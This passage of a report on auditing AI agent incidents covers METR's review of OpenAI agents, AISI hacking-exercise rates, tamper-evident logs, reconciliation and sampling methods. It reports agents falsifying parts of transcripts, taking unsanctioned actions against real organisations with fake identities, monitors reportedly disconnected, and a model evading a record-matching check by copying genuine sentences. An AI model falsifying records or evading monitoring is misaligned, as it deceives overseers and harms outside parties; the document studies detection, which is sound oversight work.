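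Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry held after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The comparison fits the investigators' limited time and access, but it is not evidence that OpenAI destroyed any logs. OpenAI became more open as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had noted gaps. METR received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and said that OpenAI had been very forthcoming. It also reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

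METR says in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers to investigate serious incidents. This concern affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on developers for continued access. This gives investigators a reason to publish less so that developers will let them investigate again.

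METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsifications METR saw were small, but they show that a developer can keep every transcript unaltered and still have a false account of what an agent did.

Casar wanted the logs themselves, but OpenAI's reply referred him to published reports and presentations, which he called insufficient. He also asked what had happened to the credentials and data that the agents had taken, including what OpenAI had kept, and about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. In his letter of September 2, Casar wrote that OpenAI had not described, confirmed or denied those cases in any document. If the reports are accurate, the logs from those tests may have gaps that no later search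 can fill. Whether this was an attempt to avoid creating records would depend on who disconnected the monitors and why.

California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, and Florida's has asked a court to stop the company's work on frontier models unless it accepts conditions that include third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. The subpoena does not mean investigators have found a violation. An Australian taskforce is considering whether the Medicare breach involved a criminal offence. Unlike METR, a state can use a subpoena to seek internal messages without relying on OpenAI's goodwill. Those messages could show when staff learned of the wiki and whether anyone tried to narrow the review.

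### Counting incidents

The number of incidents that each developer has disclosed is a poor guide to how its models behave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may have misbehaved more often, or Anthropic may have published more or looked harder, like the hospitals that found more blood clots because they scanned more for them. Lemieux and Abouzeid likewise warn that the record of 2026 incidents is "selected by disclosure".

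Figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, are easier to interpret. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

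AISI reported how many runs it checked, so readers can calculate rates. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are specific to the exercise, in which AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

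Anthropic also reported how many runs it searched in July, and six of the 141,006 were part of an incident. This share is not comparable with AISI's 8 per cent. All of AISI's agents had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained it, and most of Anthropic's hacking evaluations had no connection. OpenAI's 19 cases are even harder to turn into a rate, because the billions of runs it reviewed included ordinary training as well as evaluations, and the 19 are only the cases it published.

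AISI also had monitoring problems. The behaviour began on July 25, and its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. General security monitoring raised the alert, because AISI had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of finding out. AISI published its findings a week later, so the evidence points to a lack of monitoring rather than slow reporting. As a public body that tests other organisations' models, it also had less to lose commercially than a developer. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it missed.

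## What can a tamper-evident log prove, and what can it not?

Even if OpenAI had given Congressman Greg Casar the logs he asked for, he would have needed to know whether anyone had altered them and whether they covered everything the agents did. A tamper-evident log is built so that later changes to its entries can be detected. It addresses the first concern well but does almost nothing to show that the log is complete.

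### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Two different files with the same hash are called a collision, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for SHA-256. An auditor who holds only those 64 characters can therefore check years later whether a huge transcript has changed.

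In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash. Here is a chain for the invented break-in at the logistics firm, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters. H stands for the hash function, and the chain starts from 0000.

- Entry 1, "03:02, agent connects to practice server": H(0000 + entry 1) = 7c1e
- Entry 2, "03:10, agent connects to logistics firm's server": H(7c1e + entry 2) = b94a
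- Entry 3, "03:55, test ends with a pass": H(b94a + entry 3) = 20df

Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to say "practice server". Its hash is now e631 instead of b94a, and anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. If she replaces b94a with e631, the hash of entry 3 stops matching. If she recalculates that hash too, the log is consistent again, but it ends in 5f08 instead of 20df. Swapping two entries would also change the final value.

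Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that two different lists of entries cannot produce the same final hash unless someone has found a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. For lists of equal length, the proof works backwards from the matching final hashes. If the inputs to those hashes differ, they are a collision. If the inputs are the same, then the last entries match and so do the hashes before them, and the comparison moves back one step. Because the lists differ somewhere, the comparison must reach a collision.

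So only someone who knows that the log used to end in 20df can detect the employee's edit. Cutting off the end is even easier, because if she deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, says that a checker of the system's log needs the final hash and the number of entries from an independent source. In the current release, the same administrator controls both the log and the checker, so the chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

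Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a log designed to resist outside intruders. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on recording the runs of AI agents, the design prevents an intruder from secretly altering entries written before the break-in. The machine seals each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from that key, and destroys the old one, so the intruder finds only the current key. The design doesn't protect against a dishonest developer, who had the first key and could have kept a copy.

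### Merkle trees, checkpoints and witnesses

To check one entry against the final value of a hash chain, an auditor must recalculate the hash of every later entry. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. Suppose a developer has eight transcripts. It hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. To prove that transcript 3 is in the log, the developer gives the auditor that transcript and three hashes: the one for transcript 4, the one for the pair 1–2, and the one for the group 5–8. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root, without needing to see the other seven transcripts.

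Doubling the number of transcripts adds one hash to the proof. A tree over the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after its incidents would need proofs of 29 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte. Computing time is also a minor obstacle. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro chip, and checking a proof took about four microseconds.

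Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) showed how to prove just as briefly that entries have only been added to a log. Suppose the auditor received the root at noon, when the log held four transcripts, and again at midnight, when it held eight. The midnight root is the hash of the noon root combined with the hash for transcripts 5–8. The developer supplies the hash for transcripts 5–8, and the auditor hashes the noon root together with it. If the result equals the midnight root, nobody has changed the first four transcripts since noon.

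The noon root is useful because the auditor kept it where the developer could not reach it. In practice, a developer would send out a checkpoint, a signed statement of the root and the number of entries. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, so the developer cannot later deny having sent the checkpoint. The recipient has to be independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run within the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Checkpoints also need to be frequent, because the developer can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last one.

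A checkpoint contains no transcripts, so a developer can share it without exposing trade secrets or customers' data. If the log is built from a separate hash of each entry, the developer can erase an entry's text for privacy reasons and keep its hash to show that the entry existed. But Beshane warns that hashing does not hide predictable information. If an entry can only be "pass" or "fail", anyone who has its hash can hash both words and see which one matches.

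A dishonest developer could also keep two logs, each with valid checkpoints. It might show its insurer one that includes the connection to the logistics firm and the regulator one that doesn't. They would find out only by comparing the logs. Certificate Transparency addressed this problem across the internet for website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that a site belongs to its supposed owner. It records the certificates in public, append-only Merkle logs that anyone can monitor. Some logs also have witnesses, independent organisations that countersign a checkpoint only if it extends the previous one they saw, so a developer with two logs would have to get the same witness to sign two checkpoints that contradict each other.

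The table shows which of these arrangements would expose a dishonest log keeper.

| What the log keeper does | Hash chain that only the keeper holds | Checkpoints held by another party | Checkpoints that witnesses compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits or reorders entries | Not if the keeper recalculates the chain | Yes, for entries before the last checkpoint | Yes, for entries before the last checkpoint |
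| Cuts off the end | No | Yes, back to the last checkpoint | Yes, back to the last checkpoint |
| Shows different logs to different people | No | Only if the recipients compare them | Yes |
| Never writes the event down | No | No | No |

### Why a valid log can be incomplete

Under-recording mostly belongs in the last row. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, lists completeness as an "explicit non-goal" because the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

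Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography cannot fix omissions from a log. In the proof, an auditor must decide whether every action an agent took complied with a policy. She can answer "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", but must never give a wrong verdict. The audited company writes the log and may leave actions out, but it never invents any.

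Two different histories could produce the same log. In one, the agent took only two actions, both permitted. In the other, it also broke into the logistics firm, and the company left the break-in out of the log. The hashes, signatures and checkpoints can be identical too, so the auditor must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the break-in happened, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, which leaves "undecidable". The same is true of any log written only by the audited company, because the company could have left out a forbidden action.

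The same log can still refute a company's claim that its agent never left the practice network, if the log contains even one entry for the break-in. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record from outside the company's control that would have shown any break-in.

The proof is simple and depends mostly on the requirement that the auditor never be wrong. Real auditors accept some risk of error, and Zhao leaves out the sampling methods they use to manage it. An auditor might reasonably conclude from other evidence that a serious omission is unlikely, but the log's cryptography can't support that conclusion.

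Zhao also works through an invented case in which a firm says that a person approved every email with an attachment that its AI agent sent to outsiders in March. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes every check and lists three such emails. The firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email and which the agent doesn't control, shows four from the agent's account.

The log passes because the chain is valid for the three entries it contains. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its logging software did not cover, or the software may have dropped the entry. A person may have used the agent's account. Someone may have deleted the entry and recalculated the chain, since nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint. A checkpoint could have ruled out only that last explanation. No record shows that anyone approved the fourth email, but Zhao still calls it undecidable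 because the gateway does not show who sent it. The firm could settle the question next time by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

Numbering log entries can reveal some omissions if someone other than the audited team assigns the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for multi-agent systems in which separate recording programs monitor points an agent must pass through to act, such as model calls and tool calls. The programs number every event on each channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap, such as 41 followed by 43. This numbering can't reveal actions on channels that no program monitors.

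### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between a sealed log and an independent one. They studied harnesses, the programs that run tools on an AI model's behalf and usually also write the record of what happened. They added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding harness called aider, then made aider falsify that record in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a paragraph the model had not written, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

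The researchers had also kept a log outside the harness, which recorded the traffic between harness and model, the programs the harness started and the files it changed. Comparing this log with the harness's own record exposed all 28 falsehoods. Anything that appeared only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record had been fabricated.

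The hash chain was bound to fail because aider calculated it from a record that was already false. The outside log got a perfect score, but the test was easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. They then ran a harder test with 84 new runs and comparison rules fixed in advance. The method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

Careful reading was a poor substitute. In a separate test with 115 altered records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the unaltered originals. Panels of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the originals. Readers did worst when something was missing. Claude called seven of the 14 aider records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it also called five of 13 faithful ones unfaithful. This limits searches like Anthropic's,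 in which Claude reviewed stored transcripts. A reviewer can find a break-in recorded in a transcript but has little chance of noticing that part of the transcript is missing.

An outside log can also be misleading if it records activity at only one point. In another 14 runs, the researchers changed failed test results into passes before either the model or the record received them, so the log of model traffic contained the same false results. The log of programs still held the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A separate log of programs would probably also have recorded the real commands behind the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified.

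Dai and colleagues used only five harnesses and 14 short tasks, and they assumed that whoever ran the test environment was honest. They partly checked that assumption by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, which matched their log exactly. This check would be much weaker for a frontier developer that tests its own model, because the same company would run the test environment and keep the provider's records. A third party would need to hold one of the two records.

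Dai and colleagues had AI models examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had no suitable record, and the other three had an append-only log that the software writes itself. The sample included only software with public source code, so it doesn't show what developers use for their own evaluations.

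### Records lost by accident

The researchers also found missing records that they had not caused. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9 per cent) were missing from the saved records. Most were missing because they broke this rule or contained a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. Most of the missing calls were never carried out, but a safety evaluator may well want to know about a rejected attempt. Nothing suggests that anyone designed SWE-agent to hide them.

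Entries can also disappear when several processes write to the same log at once, because one may overwrite what another has just written. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system that checks and logs agents' actions. The log was complete when actions came one at a time, but it lost 9.66 per cent of entries with two processes writing at once, 21.93 per cent with four, and 31.32 per cent with eight. Some surviving lines were damaged, and the software that read the log skipped them without warning.

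Jing fixed the loss by making each process lock the file, write its entry in a single write and wait until the entry was on disk. No entries went missing after that, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The loss rates come from one program on one Windows computer, so we can't use them to estimate how much a frontier developer loses. But they show that a log can pass a simple test and fail under a heavy load, which matters because developers run many evaluations at the same time.

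A crash can destroy entries that are still in memory. Beshane's system handled about 27,000 requests a second when it did not wait for each record to reach the disk, but only about 240 when it did, so engineers have a strong practical reason not to wait. As a compromise, the system gives the requester a signed receipt stating whether the record is safely stored. If an operator later claims the record never existed, the requester can produce the receipt.

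A hash chain may not reveal any of these losses. If an entry disappears before the software adds it to the chain, the remaining entries will still verify. An auditor who finds that 10 per cent of entries are missing can't tell from that figure whether a software fault or a decision caused the loss. Zhao's email case includes an approval log that lost an hour of data when the firm moved it to new storage. Zhao treats the lost hour as a failure of record-keeping, but not as proof that anyone sent an email without approval. A fault becomes better evidence of avoidance if the company knew about it and didn't fix it, particularly if the fix would have been as simple as Jing's.

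### Logging standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves much of the technical detail of automatic logging to standards, two of which are in preparation. ISO says the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support compliance with the Act. VDE, a German engineering association, says the European draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what to log for monitoring after sale. The draft also refers to the ISO standard.

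Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) noted that neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final in June 2026. ISO's catalogue page lists ISO/IEC 24970 as "under publication", with final production steps that take up to seven weeks. Zhao, citing a September 12 copy of ISO's project record, reports that the standard entered the approval stage on August 28. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the catalogue entry for the European adoption, gives June 14, 2027 as the planned publication date. The formal consultation on prEN 18229-1 ran from May 28 to July 27, 2026, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), the entry in Serbia's national catalogue. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives May 30, 2027 as its planned publication date, about six months before the Act's logging rules begin to apply, so any further delay would leave companies little time to adapt.

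Zhao could not obtain either text, so it is unclear whether they require any test of completeness. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, requires agents' audit records to be tamper-evident and lists the minimum fields they should contain, but no field can reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao recommends that standards require each organisation to name a second, independent writer for every type of consequential action and to compare the two writers' records routinely.

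## How can an auditor find events that were never recorded?

Financial auditors routinely look for entries missing from books that the audited company wrote itself. The international auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes occurrence, which means that the recorded transactions really happened, from completeness, which means that the books contain every transaction they should. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that auditors test the two in opposite directions. An auditor tests occurrence by picking sales from the ledger and tracing them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders, and tests completeness by picking customer orders and tracing them forward to the ledger. If the company shipped the goods but the ledger has no such sale, she has found an omission that she could not have found by starting from the ledger.

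Auditors sometimes check recorded debts against invoices without looking for unrecorded ones, which ACCA's notes on audit monitoring list as a weakness. One suggested remedy is to examine bills and payments from after the year end, because a company that left a debt out of December's books may well pay it in January. Another is to watch the client log in to its online bank, which may show accounts the auditor didn't know about.

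The list an auditor starts from matters as much as the direction of testing. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, requires auditors who use information produced by the company to evaluate whether it is reliable, if necessary by testing its completeness. Zhao proved that an AI agent's own log cannot show whether it is complete, so an auditor cannot use it as the starting list.

### Matching an AI developer's records

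An auditor can look for unrecorded events by comparing the developer's registers of evaluations and incidents with records that other people created for other purposes, such as allocating processors or paying bills. This is called reconciliation. The table lists the main sources of these records.

| Source | Who controls it | What it can miss | Privacy or security limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, which assigns work to processors | The developer's infrastructure team | Runs on other machines; several tests inside one job | Job names can reveal unreleased projects |
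| Computing-time accounts | The cloud company, or the developer if it owns the data centre | Small runs; the purpose of the work | Totals can reveal research strategy |
| List of model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) | The developer's training team | Deleted versions; which tests anyone ran | The auditor should see the list and hashes, not the weights |
| Network gateway logs | The developer's security team or an outside supplier | Traffic that takes another route | Logs can contain staff and customer data |
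| Invoices from testing contractors | The finance department and the contractor | In-house or unpaid tests | Prices and contract terms are confidential |
| Outside evaluators' copies | The evaluator | Tests in which the evaluator took no part | Confidentiality agreements; dangerous test material |

Most of these sources are independent of the evaluation team but not of the developer. An auditor can use them to catch a team that left runs out of the register, but senior managers could have the scheduler's records altered too. Only the cloud company, the contractors and the outside evaluators hold copies that the developer can't alter.

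The auditor should agree with the developer on what counts as an evaluation before she sees any records, and should get each list directly from whoever holds it. She should not rely on labels that the evaluation team wrote. If she pulls only jobs tagged "evaluation" from the scheduler, an evaluation tagged "debug" will be missing from both lists. Starting with every job that loaded the model is safer.

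In an invented example, the scheduler lists 2,000 jobs for March that look like evaluations, and the register lists 1,950. The auditor matches 1,930 of them, leaving 70 jobs without a register entry. Of these, 45 crashed within a minute, 15 were software checks by engineers, and eight belonged to a larger test that the team had registered as a single entry. The other two were complete hacking tests, and the auditor needs to find out why nobody registered them. There are also 20 register entries without a matching job. Either those tests never ran, or they ran on machines that the scheduler doesn't cover, in which case the scheduler's list is an incomplete check on the register.

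Incidents are harder to reconcile, because no system produces a list of them for an ordinary business purpose. The best substitute is a list of the traces they leave, such as security alerts, complaints from other companies, and outside addresses that test machines contacted. In the logistics example, the gateway's log might show a connection to the firm's server. If the agent bypassed the gateway, the server's log would still show the connection, just as the German wiki's edit history recorded the activity of OpenAI's agents.

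Harmless mismatches can cause many false alarms at first. Dai and colleagues, whose outside log exposed nearly all of the altered records in their main test, had more trouble in an earlier one. That test caught 109 of 115 altered records, but under the exemptions chosen in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered ones. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's final tool output never went back to the model and so never entered the log of model traffic. Further exemptions reduced the false alarms to one. An auditor should expect to adjust her matching rules in the same way on a trial set of records, and then finalize them before the real audit.

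Privacy and security requirements limit what the auditor can copy, but much of the matching needs only a run's identifier, its time and the model version. Zhao recommends that an independent record keep only the fields needed to decide the question. For more sensitive material, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it for them.

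### How many runs to check

If both lists are electronic, software can compare every entry. The AUASB notes that such tools can test an entire population instead of a sample. The auditor needs a sample when a person must do each check, for example by reading a transcript or telephoning a contractor.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the runs on an independent list are missing from the register, and an auditor checks 150 runs picked at random from the list. Each has a 98 per cent chance of being registered, so the chance that all 150 are registered is 0.98^150, or about 4.8 per cent. The auditor therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing run. With 50 runs, the chance would be only 64 per cent.

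The number of runs an auditor has to check depends mainly on how rare the gaps are. The length of the list hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing run, she has to check about three divided by the missing share, or about 3,000 runs if one in 1,000 is missing. If a company has hidden a single run among 10,000, a sample of 150 has a 1.5 per cent chance of including it. Random checks can therefore reveal sloppy record-keeping, but they are poor at finding a single hidden test.

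If an auditor checks a sample of 150 runs from the list and finds none missing, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than about 2 per cent of the list is missing. On a list of 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic first searched in July, up to about 2,800 could still be missing. If she finds three missing runs in the sample, her best estimate is 2 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be between 0.4 and 6 per cent. She can learn more from the same effort by separately sampling the category where a missing record would do the most damage, such as hacking tests.

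### Planting events to measure the capture rate

Random checks require a list of real events. If there is no such list, the auditor can create events herself, called seeded events, and see how many the company records.

To test a developer's incident reporting, an auditor could set up decoy servers that resemble other companies' systems. A scripted program imitating an escaped agent would then connect to them from the test network 60 times over several months. One senior person at the developer has to know about the test, so that nobody sends a false report to a regulator or calls the police, but the staff who monitor the network are not told.

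If the company records all 60 events, its miss rate for such events is probably below 5 per cent. With a miss rate of exactly 5 per cent, it would have had only about a 4.6 per cent chance (0.95^60) of recording every one. Failures can be more informative because they show where records are lost. Suppose the monitoring software flags 57 of the events, staff open tickets for 48, and they classify 30 as unauthorised access. The overall capture rate is 50 per cent. The biggest loss, 18 events, came at classification, so better monitoring software would not have helped much.

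These figures apply only to events like the ones the auditor planted. If the decoys are easy to spot, she will overestimate how many real escapes the company records. Staff may also learn to recognise the decoys, or become more careful when they know a test is under way. If the register contains ten real incidents and the capture rate is 50 per cent, she can estimate that 20 occurred only if real incidents are about as easy to notice as the planted ones.

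Some seeds should come from a person or program that knows how the checks work and tries to beat them. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model their matching rules and asked it to add false passages to agents' records without triggering an alarm. The model failed in all 65 attempts where it wrote new text, but succeeded in all 35 where it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. Random seeds might never have revealed this gap. After a one-line change to the rules closed it, the model failed in all 50 further attempts.

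Seeded events can also test the auditor. Zhao proposes taking records with known violations, deleting some of the evidence, giving the records to auditors, and scoring how often they reach the right verdict or correctly say they can't tell. Zhao has not yet run this test.

### Registering evaluations in advance

An auditor's work is easier if the developer has to say what it will test before it knows the results. Medical researchers already do this by entering trials in public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov. American law requires them to submit results there for many trials within a year of finishing, so an auditor can look for registered trials whose results are missing.

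The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that no results had been submitted for 29.6 per cent of the trials that very probably required them, according to RTTNews' *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results* (2026). On March 30, 2026, the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". The count doesn't measure how often this happens, because it also includes publicly funded researchers who may have lacked time or staff. Some letters may have gone to people whose results had not yet passed the registry's quality review.

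A registry works better when the law requires people to report results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials and found that 46 per cent had summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with 77 per cent in earlier research on trials covered by a federal reporting rule. The two groups of trials may also have differed in other ways. Five years after completion, 19 per cent of the California trials had no public results, not even a conference abstract.

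*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that were subject to a 2007 American law on reporting with trials that were not. Before the law, 64 per cent of the trials were on the registry and 10 per cent had results there. Both figures were 100 per cent for trials under the law. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, ten remained unpublished and seven were published in a misleading form. All six such trials under the law were published, one of them in a misleading form. The numbers are small, and the FDA had probably seen the data anyway, since all the trials supported drugs it later approved.

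Researchers can still evade the system. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a finding by Jones and colleagues that some researchers left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. Enforcement has also been light. In October 2026, the FDA sent formal notices to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). But outsiders can use the registry without waiting for the regulator. A team at Oxford University publishes a list of overdue trials because the FDA does not, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*

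An AI developer could register an evaluation by filing a plan that names the model version, the tasks, the number of runs, the tools available to the model and the date by which it will report. If the plan specifies 200 tasks with five runs each, the auditor knows to expect 1,000 transcripts. The developer can keep the plan secret by giving an outside body only a hash of it, but that body then needs some other way to know what kind of test to expect. The reporting deadline would prevent the developer from leaving an unwelcome evaluation "in progress" indefinitely.

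Several recent proposals address parts of this problem. *Evaluation Cards (2026)*, a reporting standard, covers whether an evaluation's developers published a time-stamped plan before building it, with criteria for choosing and excluding tasks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents (2026)* recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tried, since someone who tries ten can report only the most flattering. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* proposes that high-risk organisations register research plans with an official authority. Skipping registration would then be a clear violation that a researcher could not easily excuse as an honest mistake.

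None of these is yet normal practice. *Reproducibility (2025)* noted that AI research venues did not require registration, and cited evidence that registration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who had tried it still recommended it. Registration also suits planned tests better than exploration. An engineer who notices something odd should be able to investigate it at once, so a short entry with the time, model and purpose would be more sensible than a full plan. If a developer has no duty to test, registration may give it a reason to plan fewer tests.

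### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All of these methods need an auditor who is willing to find gaps. The best experiment on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed certification, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid them, often paying less than it would have cost to take the readings. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded that auditors had probably never taken some of the readings they reported.

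The experiment covered 473 plants, half of which the researchers placed at random under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
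- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat visits.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do so. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement. The plants also reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

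The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They found some weaker evidence that linking pay to accuracy had an effect of its own. Adopting only one change, such as paying auditors from a central fund, might therefore achieve much less.

The repeat visits worked because the agency could measure the same chimney again a few days later. An auditor can similarly rerun an AI evaluation on a saved checkpoint if the developer has kept the checkpoint, tools and settings. She can't rerun an incident this way, since a break-in that happened once may not happen again. Gujarat's auditors also knew which readings they had to report, so the experiment is better evidence about false reports than about events missing from every list.

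### Audits of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose regular independent audits of frontier AI companies, covering the organisation as well as its models. They argue that outsiders can't tell from published information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Auditors would therefore see records of computing use and internal decisions, and interview staff. An auditor needs these kinds of access for reconciliation.

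Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's own statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An audit at the levels available now could therefore miss a well-hidden evaluation.

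The independence rules that Brundage and colleagues propose address some of the problems in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors. A central part of the Gujarat experiment was changing the practice of having the audited company pay the auditor, but Brundage and colleagues only call for urgent work on alternatives to that practice.

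Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of the computing they use to run models goes to internal use, averaged over a month, with sensitive details going only to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements. They want the figure to indicate how capable and how heavily used the internal models are, but similar totals could also help an auditor reconcile records. If a developer's accounts attribute 100,000 processor-hours to evaluations and the entries in its register add up to only 60,000, the auditor knows she still has to find the work that used the other 40,000.

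Developers have tried giving outsiders some access. Anthropic gave METR internal documents and answered its questions for a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters to attack. Companies can therefore share confidential material without publishing it. But the outside reviewers and testers examined safeguards and arguments about risk, not whether a list of evaluations was complete. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents comes closer to that task because it also covers transcripts from other periods.

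### Tests that nobody ran

If a manager decides in a conversation not to test a model for some danger, there will be no job, invoice, transcript or network traffic for an auditor to compare with the developer's records. Seeded events will not reveal the decision, and neither will a registry if the developer never filed a plan. An auditor may learn of it from staff interviews or from minutes of a meeting that rejected the test. If nobody ever suggested the test, there is no decision to find. These methods can also miss a test that did take place, for example if an engineer ran it on a machine outside the company's systems and told no one.

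An auditor can identify a missing test more reliably if someone with authority has already required the developer to run it. The FDA, for example, sometimes approves a drug or medical device on condition that the manufacturer does further studies. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found that hundreds of these studies were behind schedule. A journalist could count the late studies because the FDA had a list of them, although the list did not make the manufacturers finish on time.

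## Which statistical signs reveal missing records?

Reconciliation can show an auditor which entries are missing, but only if the organisation shares its records. Researchers and regulators have often had less, such as two incomplete lists or a set of published totals. They have used statistics to estimate how many events went unrecorded, or to spot figures that would be unlikely if the records were complete.

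### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of the same kind of event.

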